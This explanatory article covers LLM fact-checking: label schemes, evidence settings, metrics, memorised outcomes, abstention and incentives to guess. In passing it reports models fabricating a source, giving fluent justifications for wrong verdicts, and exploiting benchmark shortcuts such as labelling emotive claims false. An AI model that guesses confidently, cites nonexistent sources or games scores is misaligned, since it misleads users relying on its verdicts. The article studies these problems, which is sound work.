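# Automated fact-checking with large language models: verdicts with and without evidence

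## What a fact-checking verdict is and three ways to ask a model for one

Automated fact-checking is the use of software to judge whether statements are true. The survey *Automated Fact Checking* (2018) takes its definition from journalism, where a fact-checker researches evidence for a claim, works out its context and reasons about what the evidence implies. The software is meant to take over some of this work. In recent years it has often been a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which learns from a very large body of text and writes text in reply to a prompt. A user enters a claim, and the model replies with a label such as true, false or unknown, often with a few sentences of justification.

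A model may label a claim using only the claim itself, a study that someone supplies with it, or the results of a web search. The label looks the same in all three cases. An accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows which method was used and what the label was supposed to mean.

### Claims, evidence and labels

A claim is a single statement that someone could check. Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020) introduced SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, in *Fact or Fiction*. They require each claim to state one finding about one aspect of a scientific entity or process, and to be verifiable from a single source. "The R0 of the novel coronavirus is 2.5" qualifies (R0 is the number of people whom one infected person infects on average). A statement that the government should make people stand six feet apart does not qualify because it is an opinion. A sentence about how far droplets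 travel and how long they stay in the air has to be split into two claims. A claim also needs enough context to stand alone. In *AVeriTeC*, a dataset of claims that professional fact-checkers had already investigated, Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) give the example "We have 21 million unemployed", which nobody can check without knowing who "we" are. Annotators filled in such gaps before anyone looked for evidence.

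Evidence is the text that bears on the claim, and the verdict is the label that a checker gives after weighing it. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, write the whole task as a function:

FC(c, S) → (l, E), with E ⊆ S

Here c is the claim, S is a set of sentences, l is the label, and E is the part of S that justifies the label. If S is empty, E is empty too, and the reader has no sentences to look up in support of the label.

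The most common labels are supported, refuted and not enough information (NEI). *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) applies them to claims checked against Wikipedia. SciFact uses the same three labels but assigns them to a claim paired with a research abstract. The follow-up *SciFact-Open* (2022) writes the label as y(c, a), where c is the claim and a is the abstract, and uses NEI for any abstract without evidence about the claim. So a claim in FEVER is NEI when nothing in Wikipedia settles it, while a claim in SciFact is NEI with respect to a particular abstract, and another abstract may settle it. When a model answers from memory, "unknown" means that the model's own knowledge is not enough to settle the claim.

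AVeriTeC adds a fourth label, conflicting evidence/cherry-picking, for claims on which sources disagree and claims that are technically true but misleading, such as "Alice has never lost an election" when Alice has only ever run unopposed. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking website, covers the same range with six ratings. Adair (2013), in *Principles of PolitiFact*, defines "Half True" as partly accurate but missing important details or context, and "Mostly False" as containing an element of truth while ignoring critical facts. (An earlier description by Adair lists "Barely True" instead of "Mostly False".) "False" and "Pants on Fire" both mean inaccurate, and differ only in that "Pants on Fire" claims are also ridiculous. To choose between them, a model has to guess a judgement that is as much about tone as fact.

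| Scheme | Labels | What the checker judges the claim against |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | supported, refuted, NEI | opening sections of Wikipedia pages |
| SciFact | supports, refutes, NEI | one research abstract at a time |
| AVeriTeC | supported, refuted, not enough evidence, conflicting evidence/cherry-picking | web pages that annotators found |
| PolitiFact | True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False, Pants on Fire | interviews and sources that its reporters gathered |

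Labels with the same name do not always have the same threshold. Two of these projects discuss the same sentence, "Shakira is Canadian". Thorne and colleagues advised their annotators to answer NEI even when they had a sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer, because people can hold two citizenships and annotators were not to add their own world knowledge. Schlichtkrull and colleagues let annotators answer refuted, because so much information about Shakira is available, and none of it mentions Canada, that a hidden Canadian citizenship is extremely unlikely.

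Journalists and dataset builders also treat missing evidence differently. PolitiFact has no "unknown" rating, and Adair puts the burden of proof on the person who made the statement. Many fact-checking organisations rate a claim false if they find nothing to support it. Schlichtkrull and colleagues took the claims in their dataset from fact-checking websites, but told annotators to use the label "not enough evidence" in such cases, whatever the organisation had decided.

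### "Is it true?" and "does this study support it?"

The labels do not clearly distinguish whether a claim is true from whether a study supports it. The claim's truth depends on facts about the world, but a careful reader can tell from the text alone whether the study supports the claim, without knowing whether the study is correct.

In a small hypothetical trial, 24 people with colds drink tea made from tamsel, an imaginary herb, and their colds end a day sooner than those of people who drink hot water. Tamsel actually does nothing, and the result was luck. The trial still supports the false claim that tamsel tea shortens colds and contradicts the true claim that it does not. A checker that has only the trial as evidence is therefore correct to label the false claim "supported", but a reader who takes that label to mean "true" will wrongly believe that the tea works.

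Wadden and colleagues chose the narrower question because an accurate overall truth label for a scientific claim would take a systematic review by a team of experts, whereas one trained annotator can compare a claim with an abstract. No claim in SciFact has contradictory labels. But when they ran their system on claims about COVID-19, it found one abstract reporting that viral loads fell after treatment with the drug combination lopinavir/ritonavir, and another reporting that the combination had failed to cure patients. The first supported the claim that the drugs had produced favourable clinical responses and the second refuted it, so reading the abstracts more accurately would not remove the conflict. The narrower question is also the one to ask when checking whether a real paper has been cited for something it does not show.

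Fact-checking systems assume that their evidence documents are factual, as *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) notes, so the documents have to be trustworthy. This assumption is usually why a claim labelled "supported" is also treated as true. It is reasonable for an encyclopaedia entry on the population of a county, but much less so for a single trial. Schlichtkrull and colleagues warn that their labels relate only to the evidence that annotators recovered, and that they did not intend the dataset for "truth-telling".

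Whether a claim is true can also depend on the date, which a label does not show. PolitiFact rules on what was known when the speaker made the statement. AVeriTeC's annotators were restricted to documents from before the claim, but some later material got through because search engines date pages imperfectly. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) includes the option of putting the date in the prompt, because the truth of a claim like "Alice is the CEO of Company X" depends on the month.

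### What goes into the prompt and what comes out

Niwa and colleagues built a Japanese test set of 1,913 claims from chatbot answers and tested models on the same claims under different conditions, so their prompts illustrate the settings well.

A **memory-only** prompt contains the claim, a definition of each label and an instruction to judge from the model's own knowledge, choosing NEI if that knowledge is not sufficient. The model returns one line with a label. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar prompt for PolitiFact claims. It adds the speaker's name, gives PolitiFact's six definitions with NEI as a seventh option, and asks for a justification. Without a search tool, the justification comes from the same memory as the label, so it is not independent evidence for the label.

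In the **source-given** method, the prompt also contains a text. In the easiest version used by Niwa and colleagues, this text is the passage the human annotators relied on. In a harder version, it is up to 6,000 characters of the page around that passage, and the model has to find the relevant part. The instructions are to use the evidence and no outside knowledge. The output may be a label alone or, as in SciFact, a label with the sentences that justify it.

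**Search-based.** The system has to find the evidence before it judges the claim. Some models have built-in web search, and DeVerna and colleagues tested several of these with default search settings. In *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (2023), the model wrote its own Google queries, and the experimenters removed any results from PolitiFact, whose verdicts it was supposed to predict. Other systems search a stored collection instead of the live web. All of these are forms of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system retrieves documents, adds them to the prompt, then generates the answer. The output can include links, though a link does not prove that the model based its verdict on that page.

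Some tests fall in between. In a "search-like" condition, Niwa and colleagues give the model extracts from up to ten pages, including the deciding passage if the annotators had cited one. The model must choose what to rely on, but it doesn't search.

The definition of a label can change depending on whether the model is given evidence. In Niwa and colleagues' memory-only prompt, "Supported" means that the statement is correct. When a source is provided, it means that the evidence shows the statement to be correct, which is much closer to the support question than to the truth question. DeVerna and colleagues define "True" as "the statement is accurate" in both of their prompts, and change only the instructions about what information to use. If the supplied text is wrong, a model following their prompt has no clear way to tell which of the two questions to answer. A model can also still use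 its memory when given a text. Deng and colleagues point out that a correct verdict may come from the documents, from training, or from a mixture of the two.

### Accuracy and macro-F1

Accuracy is the share of claims on which the model's verdict matches the reference label, which people usually assign. It is simple to understand but can be misleadingly high when most claims have the same label. If eight of ten claims are true and two are false, a model that always answers "true" has an accuracy of 80% without detecting either false claim.

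Macro-F1 exposes this by scoring every label separately. For a given label, precision (P) is the share of the model's uses of that label that were correct, and recall (R) is the share of the claims deserving the label that received it. The two combine into

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

and macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the labels. In the example, precision for "true" is 8/10 and recall is 8/8, so F1 is 1.6/1.8, or 0.89. For "false" the model found nothing, and F1 is 0. The average is 0.44.

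The problem arises in practice because fact-checkers mostly pick claims that look wrong. In AVeriTeC's development set, the part of the data that researchers use while building a system, 305 of 500 claims are refuted. A program that always answered "refuted" would score 61% accuracy and a macro-F1 of about 0.19. *INFACT* (Rothermel, Braun and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o reached only 52.6% accuracy on the same claims when asked for verdicts in a single prompt with no evidence.

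Macro-F1 can also be misleading. The score expected from random guessing depends on the number of labels. It is 0.313 on the three labels of Niwa and colleagues and would be about 0.16 on the six PolitiFact ratings in DeVerna and colleagues' sample, so a score of 0.3 is slightly below chance on the first and nearly twice chance on the second. DeVerna and colleagues also leave NEI out of the average, because PolitiFact has no such rating. The average can hide very poor performance on a single label. In the tests of Schlichtkrull and colleagues, ChatGPT's macro-F1 of 0.39 combined F1 scores of 0.71 for refuted claims, 0.62 for supported claims, 0.20 for not enough evidence and 0.02 for conflicting evidence.

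Neither number shows whether the model had a good reason for its verdict. ChatGPT correctly answered "supported" when asked about the vitamins in a cup of dandelion greens, but it cited a US Department of Agriculture statement that does not exist. Several benchmarks therefore have a stricter score that counts a verdict only if the system also produced the right evidence. The first FEVER system labelled 50.91% of claims correctly, but its score fell to 31.87% when supported and refuted verdicts also needed correct evidence.

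The reference labels are also imperfect. Agreement between annotators was 0.68 in FEVER, 0.75 in SciFact and 0.62 in AVeriTeC, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, though the formulas differed slightly. Rothermel and colleagues reviewed 20 of their system's answers that were marked wrong on AVeriTeC. In more than half, they found the official answer at least debatable or their system's answer a valid alternative. A difference of a few points of accuracy between two good systems may therefore be due to errors or ambiguity in the labels.

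### From pipelines to a single prompt

Thorne and colleagues built FEVER because earlier datasets for checking claims against sources held only a few hundred claims, too few to train on. Annotators took sentences from the openings of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages, turned them into claims, and altered many by negating them or swapping one thing for another. In a separate round, annotators labelled the resulting 185,445 claims. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) stresses that the task differs from ordinary tests of whether one sentence implies another because the system has to find its evidence in a large collection. In early systems, one component fetched documents that shared words with the claim, another picked out sentences, and a classifier chose the label. Soleimani, Monz and Worring (2019), in *BERT for Evidence Retrieval and Claim Verification*,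 used two separately trained copies of the language model BERT, one for picking sentences and one for labelling, and reached 69.7% on FEVER's strict score. SciFact applied the same design to science, with 1,409 claims and 5,183 abstracts. Its claims began as sentences in which one paper cites another. Such sentences are mostly right about the papers they cite, so an expert wrote negated versions to obtain claims that the abstracts refute. The survey *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (2021) still describes the field in these stages, with claim detection at the start and writing justifications at the end.

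*Language Models as Fact Checkers?* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2020) dropped retrieval and asked a language model to judge FEVER claims from memory. The model beat random guessing, and a version with extra training compared well with standard baselines, but it did not beat systems that could consult a knowledge base. AVeriTeC followed in 2023, in response to complaints that FEVER-style claims were artificial and that datasets of real claims had poor evidence, some of it published after the claim. It has 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. In its 2024 competition, described in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024), one team titled its entry "Re-framing automated fact-checking as a simple RAG task". Rothermel and colleagues won by using GPT-4o, with no additional training and six prompts, to interpret the claim, pose ten questions, search a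 stored collection, answer the questions, give a verdict and justify it. A year later, DeVerna and colleagues used one prompt. The distinction between finding evidence and judging it still mattered, but it had become hard to see from the labels alone. When Rothermel and colleagues removed the search step and let GPT-4o answer its own ten questions from memory, accuracy on the development set fell only from 72.4% to 71.0%. The model's training data ran into 2023 and probably included many of the claims, along with the evidence about them.

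## Verdicts from the model's memory alone

GPT-4o lost little accuracy on AVeriTeC without a search step. Either the model knew a great deal about the world, or its training text already included the verdicts on those claims. The two explanations are hard to separate because in both cases the model, with no evidence to read, bases its label on what it learned in training.

### From the prompt to the label

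A language model predicts text. Given everything in the prompt so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, a token being a word or part of a word. If a fact-checking prompt asks for a label and nothing else, the verdict is a prediction of which label comes next. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, measured this prediction directly. They told Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to answer True or False from its own knowledge, and compared the probabilities of the two words. In effect:

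P(true) = p("True") / (p("True") + p("False"))

If the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "True" and 0.2 to "False", with the rest spread over other words, P(true) is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75 and the verdict is "true". Such verdicts are right 75% of the time only if the model is well calibrated.

If the prompt allows only "true" and "false", a model has to choose one even when it has no information about the claim. A third label such as "no verdict" lets the model abstain, but it may not use the label in the right cases.

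The probabilities come from training, in which developers adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts a huge body of text well. They depend on what appeared in that text about a subject, how often it appeared, and the date the text ends (the training cutoff), not on a table of claims marked true or false. Many pages imply that Zürich is in Switzerland, but very few mention how much Serbia's farm exports grew in early 2011. If many pages repeat a false belief and few correct it, the model may give the false version a higher probability than the true one.

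### Recall of how the story ended

In April 2020 Facebook was removing posts that said COVID-19 had been made in a laboratory. On 27 May 2021 it began to allow them again, because the idea had started to attract serious attention. Lu and Setiawan use this case to show that a model trained on later text can draw on a debate that no fact-checker had access to in April 2020. A benchmark score does not distinguish whether the model recalled the outcome or reasoned from what people could know at the time.

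The recalled text may be a published fact-check of the same claim. AVeriTeC's claims come from fact-checking websites, and developers collect much of their training text from the open web. This is one form of leakage, and it is hard to prove for any single verdict. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) says leakage is a significant challenge to identify and measure, and that even newer datasets predate the cutoffs of the models it covers. Its experiments include a memory-only baseline for this reason. This baseline shows how much the evidence adds, but it cannot separate a remembered fact-check from general knowledge.

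Lu and Setiawan tested for recall by replacing the names and dates in 2,554 AVeriTeC claims labeled supported or refuted with placeholders. In "Russia has developed a new vaccine to fight COVID-19", the software replaced "Russia" with a placeholder for a country and "COVID-19" with a placeholder for a person, having mistaken it for somebody's name. Qwen's P(true) for this claim fell from 1.00 to 0.00.

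Without names, the model called almost everything false. Recall on true claims fell from 0.42 to 0.13, while recall on false claims rose from 0.85 to 0.94. Accuracy across all the claims fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%, because calling almost everything false is right 68% of the time in this dataset.

Nobody could check the masked vaccine claim, so some of the fall must come from lost information rather than lost memories. To estimate how much, Lu and Setiawan repeated the test with GPT-2-XL, whose training text ends in December 2017, before 97.5% of the claims. Masking the names raised its recall on true claims from 0.39 to 0.69, and they conclude that most of Qwen's fall reflects remembered outcomes. GPT-2-XL is a weak comparison, though, because it could barely do the task even with the names showing. Its accuracy was then 60.6%, worse than answering "false" every time, so masking had little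 room to lower its performance.

Results within Qwen are better evidence against a general drift towards "false", which should have affected true and false claims about equally. Masking lowered P(true) by an average of 0.28 for true claims and 0.09 for false ones. This is not conclusive either, because false claims started lower and had less room to fall. The same pattern appeared in phi-4, a Microsoft model.

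None of this shows whether a model is drawing on a fact-check, a news report or an encyclopaedia entry. The source matters a lot to anyone who wants to use a benchmark score to predict how the model will do on a new claim, though it hardly matters to someone asking about an old one.

### Five models and 61,514 claims

Most tests of memory-only verdicts use English claims, often about American politics. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) collected 61,514 claims in 30 languages, dating from 2007 to 2024. They combined X-Fact, an existing multilingual dataset, with newer verdicts that fact-checking organisations had published in a machine-readable format, and removed claims that made sense only with a picture or video.

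Saju and colleagues asked the models to fact-check a batch of statements, labeling each one "true", "false" or, if they could not decide, "no verdict". The models were not allowed to give explanations. The fact-checkers' own ratings had more categories, so the researchers merged them. They counted "partly false/misleading" as false, so a model that answered "true" to a half-true statement was marked wrong.

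| Model | No verdict | Accuracy when it gave a verdict | Correct verdicts, as a share of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 73.3% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.6% | 69.4% | 58% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 10.4% | 63.8% | 57% |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 25.6% | 54.6% | 41% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 36.7% | 53.4% | 34% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. GPT-4o was the most accurate model when it answered, but it declined so often that the older GPT-3.5 gave correct verdicts on many more claims. GPT-4o also gave fewer wrong verdicts, on about 15% of all claims, compared with 25% for GPT-3.5 and 32% for the smaller LLaMA. Which model is better for fact-checking depends on how much harm a wrong verdict does.

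Accuracy varied by language for all five models. Saju and colleagues analysed GPT-3.5's errors in more detail and found that it was wrong on 49.9% of Serbian claims and 46% of Arabic ones, compared with 17.1% in German and 12.5% in Dutch. Its error rate was 37.1% on claims about the economy and environment and 21.9% on claims about health and pandemics. The rate could be higher still when difficulties combined, reaching 67.6% for older Serbian claims about the economy or environment that were stated as facts.

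Saju and colleagues also compared claims stated as facts with claims expressed as opinions, using GPT-3.5 to sort them. All five models were more accurate on the opinions. GPT-4o scored 78.8% on opinions and 64.8% on facts, and Mixtral scored 60.9% and 43.2%. Saju and colleagues suggest that the models judge by tone, formality and plausibility, which help less with plain factual statements.

The result is hard to interpret because the "opinion" category includes many factual claims. For example, GPT-3.5 classified as opinion a German claim that the coronavirus contains parts of HIV and was therefore created in a laboratory. It put about 60% of the dataset in this category, although a manual review confirmed its classification in 48 of 50 cases. If striking claims like this one are false more often than dry statistics, a model that tends to answer "false" will do better on them even if it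 knows no more about them.

### Claims from after the cutoff

Saju and colleagues found that GPT models were more accurate on claims made after their training cutoff, although accuracy should fall on such claims if the models relied only on memory. GPT-4o was right on 72.6% of claims from before its October 2023 cutoff and 80.5% of later ones, and GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 66.1% to 79.8%. The models may still have seen relevant text in training, because a claim can be newer than the event it describes and OpenAI may have continued to train its models on later data. To reduce the first problem, Saju and colleagues collected 3,033 claims from August 2024 to February 2025 and selected those about events after the cutoff. GPT-4o gave a verdict on 917 of 1,970 such claims, and 83.5% of these verdicts were right.

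Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *RealFactBench*, found the opposite. All seven models they compared did worse on claims from 2025 than on claims from before 2024, when allowed to answer "Unknown". GPT-4o's macro-F1 fell from 0.70 to 0.49, and its share of "Unknown" answers rose from 7.5% to 29%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the most recent models, had the smallest drop in macro-F1, from 0.73 to 0.64.

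The choice of score could explain much of this disagreement. Saju and colleagues report accuracy here rather than macro-F1. If most of their newer claims are false, as is usual for claims that fact-checkers select, a model could score well by labelling nearly everything false. Yang and colleagues found a similar shortcut in Moonshot-V1, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which labelled emotionally charged statements as rumours without sufficient evidence and still got a relatively high score.

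### Reading the model's internal signals

Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, argue that systems built around search waste what the model has already learned. Searching also takes time, and a bad search can return irrelevant text. In their timings, a verdict took 950 milliseconds on average with search and 250 when they asked the model directly.

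When they asked the model for a verdict, they gave it ten worked examples and requested a sentence or two of explanation followed by TRUE or FALSE, with no "unknown" option. Most of the 18 methods they compared instead feed the model the claim and measure what happens inside it as it processes the words, without asking it anything.

The simplest signal of this kind is the probability of the claim's own wording. After "The city of Zürich is in", a model should assign a much higher probability to "Switzerland" than to "Norway". But a true statement can also have a low probability if it concerns something obscure or phrases a familiar fact in an unusual way. In a test that grouped claims by how many people look up their subject on Wikipedia, signals based on wording did worst on the least popular subjects.

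Other methods use the hidden states, which are lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token. The method that Vazhentsev and colleagues propose, INTRA, works in three steps:

- In each of the middle layers, it combines the hidden states of the claim's tokens into a single list of numbers, h, giving more weight to some tokens than others.
- A simple classifier turns this list into a probability that the claim is true, p = σ(W·h), where W is a set of learned weights and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.
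- It puts the probabilities from the different layers on a common scale and adds them up, again with learned weights, to get one score.

INTRA learns its weights from claims already marked true or false, so it needs labelled examples as well as access to the model's internals. Someone chatting with ChatGPT has neither. INTRA takes 56 milliseconds and outputs a score, and somebody still has to decide how high the score must be to count as "true".

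Vazhentsev and colleagues therefore compare methods using measures that do not depend on a cut-off. ROC-AUC is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen false claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one, with 50 for guessing and 100 for perfect separation. PR-AUC is based on the share of claims flagged as false that really are false, averaged over stricter and looser cut-offs. Neither is a percentage of correct verdicts.

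Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, had an average ROC-AUC of 69.1 over nine datasets when it answered from memory, and 76.5 when it also received the top five Google snippets. GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model, did better from memory than Phi-4-mini did with the snippets, averaging 84.0. The corresponding PR-AUC figures were 64.5, 67.1 and 78.3.

Nearly all of the average gain from search came from four of the nine datasets. On the other five, search changed Phi-4-mini's ROC-AUC by about one point or less. One of those five consists of sentences that place a city in a country, and Phi-4-mini already scored 96 on it from memory. Search raised its score from 53 to 72 on AVeriTeC and from 51 to 73 on the multilingual claims of X-Fact. From memory, Phi-4-mini was close to guessing on both, while GPT-4.1 scored 76.7 on AVeriTeC and 62.8 on X-Fact, the latter ten points below Phi-4-mini with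 search. Some of the search snippets may have come from published fact-checks of the same claims, which would make search look better than it would on a new claim.

INTRA shows a similar split. With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B it averaged 77.7, which matched asking the model directly with search and was three points better than asking it without search. On AVeriTeC, however, INTRA scored 66.7, while asking with search scored 74.4. With Phi-4-mini, INTRA was barely better than asking the model directly, and three earlier methods scored higher. Internal signals take little compute and can recover some knowledge that a direct question misses, but they cannot supply information that was absent from the training text.

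### Health rumours and clinical claims

Health is one of the subjects on which memory-only verdicts look strongest. In *Identification of Online Health Information Using Large Pretrained Language Models*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave four models 2,708 items from Tencent Fact Check, a Chinese site that debunks rumours. ChatGPT-4, Baidu's Ernie Bot and iFLYTEK Spark each got about 87% right, and ChatGPT-3.5 got 82%. Answering "false" every time would have scored 75%.

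Tan and colleagues prompted the models to answer "true" or "false" with a brief explanation. The prompt's only worked example was the false claim that drinking too much soda can cause leukaemia. In 28 cases a model answered "uncertain" or something similar, and the researchers counted these cautious answers as errors.

The false claims that the models accepted were often popular health beliefs with no good science behind them. Tan and colleagues attributed the models' rejection of true claims to gaps in specialist knowledge. All four models were wrong on the same 66 items, most often on food for mothers and infants and on disputed questions of nutrition. If their errors had been independent, all four would have been wrong on about one item. The models probably share mistakes because they learned from similar text, so asking a second chatbot is a weak check on the first.

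Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn (2026) ran a smaller, more specialised test in *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt*. They wrote 20 clinical claims, half true and half false, mostly about what drugs are for, when to avoid them and what side effects they have. The prompt again allowed only "True" or "False". GPT-4o agreed with three pharmacists on all 20 claims, and OpenBioLLM-70B, an open model specialised in medicine, agreed on 19. It wrongly rejected the claim that the antihistamine chlorphenamine can relieve allergy symptoms in children as young as one month.

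A model with a perfect score on 20 claims could still have a true error rate of up to about 14%. The claims also resemble entries in a drug reference book, and training text repeats such statements in much the same words. Ryan and colleagues used GPT-4o through the ChatGPT website and did not report whether web browsing was off, so GPT-4o's result may not come purely from memory.

Another part of their study shows that medical advice can fail to convey urgency even when every sentence in it passes as true, a problem that true/false labels cannot capture. GPT-4o wrote advice for a hypothetical 23-year-old woman who takes isotretinoin, an acne drug that can harm a fetus, and thinks she may be pregnant. Both models then checked the advice, this time with intermediate labels and "uncertain" available. Each model picked out 13 claims and rated them all true. The pharmacists found 16 claims and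 rated three of them only "mostly true". They objected that the advice understated the importance of folic acid and was inconsistent about when to stop the drug. The advice was to stop after a positive pregnancy test in one passage and immediately, as the pharmacists wanted, in another. A separate prompt asking for contradictions did not reveal this one.

### Which claims memory handles well

Memory works best for stable facts that many texts repeat, and for famous rumours that many texts debunk. All five models that Saju and colleagues tested rejected the claim that the coronavirus contains parts of HIV. But none rejected the false claim that the Indonesian shop chain Alfamart was giving away 6,000 coupons to help fight COVID-19; four called it true and GPT-4o gave no verdict. On the true claim about Serbian farm exports, two models answered "false", two gave no verdict and only Mixtral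 was right. Little text exists about the coupons or the exports, so a model may have no information about them even if it has plenty about the pandemic or Serbia.

Recent events are difficult for the same reason. In tests by Yang and colleagues, GPT-4o answered "Unknown" to 32% of claims about reported events and 4% of claims about general knowledge. On general knowledge, the seven models rarely declined to answer, but their macro-F1 was only between 0.54 and 0.60. Some of these claims came from a collection of chatbot errors, which tend to sound plausible. All the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models have later cutoffs and probably know more, but some claims will always be too new or too obscure to appear in the training text.

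A reader cannot tell from a model's explanation whether its verdict is correct. Tan and colleagues gave their four models the claim that water left over from washing rice "can be used for beauty", which the experts rated false. All four called it true, and their explanations were as fluent as the ones they gave for correct verdicts. This is unsurprising, because the prompt put the verdict before the explanation, and a model can write reasons for either label. Even when the explanation comes first, it draws on the same memory as the verdict. OpenBioLLM-70B wrote of chlorphenamine that "the evidence does not support the claim", though the prompt had supplied no evidence.

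## The "unknown" label and confidence without support

An "unknown" verdict can mean that the model did not learn the relevant fact in training, or that the evidence supplied does not settle the claim. Either can be true without the other. For example, the claim might be that a bridge opened in 1931, and the page supplied as evidence might describe only the bridge's length and colour. A model that learned the opening date in training should answer "true" from memory, but "not enough information" (NEI) if the prompt restricts it to the page. If the page does give the date, a model that learned nothing about the bridge in training should answer "unknown" from memory but can still give a firm verdict from the page.

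The difference affects what to do next. If the model lacks the fact, a search may help. If the source doesn't address the claim, the checker needs another source, and sometimes none exists because nobody has done the study.

### Silence mistaken for refutation

A checker can also go wrong by treating a source that never mentions a claim as if it contradicted the claim. Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had to guard against this in *LLMpedia*, where they measured how much of a model's memory is accurate. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 mini write about a million encyclopedia articles with no sources. A second model, GPT-4.1 nano, extracted up to ten claims from each article in a sample and compared them with the Wikipedia article on the same subject. On average, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2%, and did not settle the other 30.5%. Counting every unsettled claim as refuted would have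 raised the share of false claims from 1.2% to 31.7%.

The prompt for the checking model therefore includes the rule "Absence of evidence is NOT evidence of absence". It allows "refuted" only when the evidence contains a statement that is incompatible with the claim. The prompt's example is a claim that a school was founded in 1920, which is refuted by a text that dates the founding to 1850, whereas a text that only places the school in Paris and mentions its art programmes is insufficient. Software also searched the explanations of "refuted" verdicts for phrases such as "does not mention" and changed those verdicts to "insufficient". This affected 2.3% of the "refuted" verdicts.

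The software could only catch cases in which the model's explanation included a statement that the evidence did not address the claim. A person who reviewed 99 of the verdicts based on Wikipedia, 33 for each label, agreed with 94% of the "insufficient" verdicts, 88% of the "supported" ones and 82% of the "refuted" ones. Saeed and Razniewski attribute the lower agreement on "refuted" verdicts to disagreements over whether a text contradicts a claim or fails to mention it.

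The strict rule misses some false claims because it never counts an omission as evidence, though omissions are sometimes informative. A long biography that never mentions a Nobel Prize is good evidence that its subject did not win one, yet under this rule the claim that they did is "insufficient". AVeriTeC's annotators could reason from omissions, so they could reject "Shakira is Canadian". Some of the unsettled claims must therefore be false, which makes the 1.2% a low estimate of how many claims were false. Others may be true but covered on a Wikipedia page that the checker never opened, since it looked up only the article's own subject.

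### Why models guess

Models often give a firm verdict when "unknown" would be the better answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) traces this partly to how developers score them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a version of the paper in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). A hallucination is a confident, plausible falsehood. Under plain accuracy scoring, a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns 0, so a model scores best by always guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the 2025 paper reviews give no credit for "I don't know".

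The paper proposes to penalise wrong answers and to tell the model the penalty in the prompt. A right answer still earns 1 and abstaining earns 0, but a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold chosen by the people running the test. If p is the probability that the model's answer is right, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

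which is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 here, which does not match its own formula.) A model that is 60% sure then expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering and should abstain.

| Chance of being right | Expected score from answering, plain accuracy | Expected score from answering, t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
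| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Some school exams, including older versions of the American SAT, have long used penalties of this kind. In fact-checking tests, unlike most benchmarks, NEI is sometimes the correct label and earns full credit. But if the reference label is "true" or "false", an unsure model that answers "unknown" still scores no better than one that guesses wrong.

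The size of the penalty for a wrong verdict can change which model looks better. In the tests by Saju and colleagues, GPT-4o was right on 42% of all claims and wrong on 15%, while GPT-3.5 was right on 58% and wrong on 25%. If a wrong verdict loses one point, GPT-3.5 scores about 0.32 points per claim and GPT-4o scores 0.27. If it loses three, GPT-4o scores higher, but both models fall below zero, which is worse than abstaining on every claim. The models might have answered differently if the prompt had mentioned a penalty.

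Some of the pressure comes earlier, when the model is learning to predict text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proves a lower bound on errors for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a well-calibrated model will get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can add to the problem. Developers often train models on human ratings of their answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. (Confident wording can also sway people who read a chatbot's verdicts.)

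The scoring argument shows that guessing raises the expected score, but not that any particular model guesses for this reason. *Veri-R1* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that rewards matter. It trained small open models to check claims by searching a fixed collection of documents. A correct "support" or "refute" earned the full reward for the label only if the model also cited all the right evidence, while a correct NEI earned it without any. After this training, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on the NEI claims in SciFact rose from 64% to 90%. On supported claims, where a correct answer also needed the right evidence, it rose only from 2% to 11%. Accuracy on NEI claims did not improve in every case, as Llama3.2-3B went from 42% to 74% on those in SciFact but fell from 36% to 32% on those in FEVEROUS, a successor to FEVER that adds tables.

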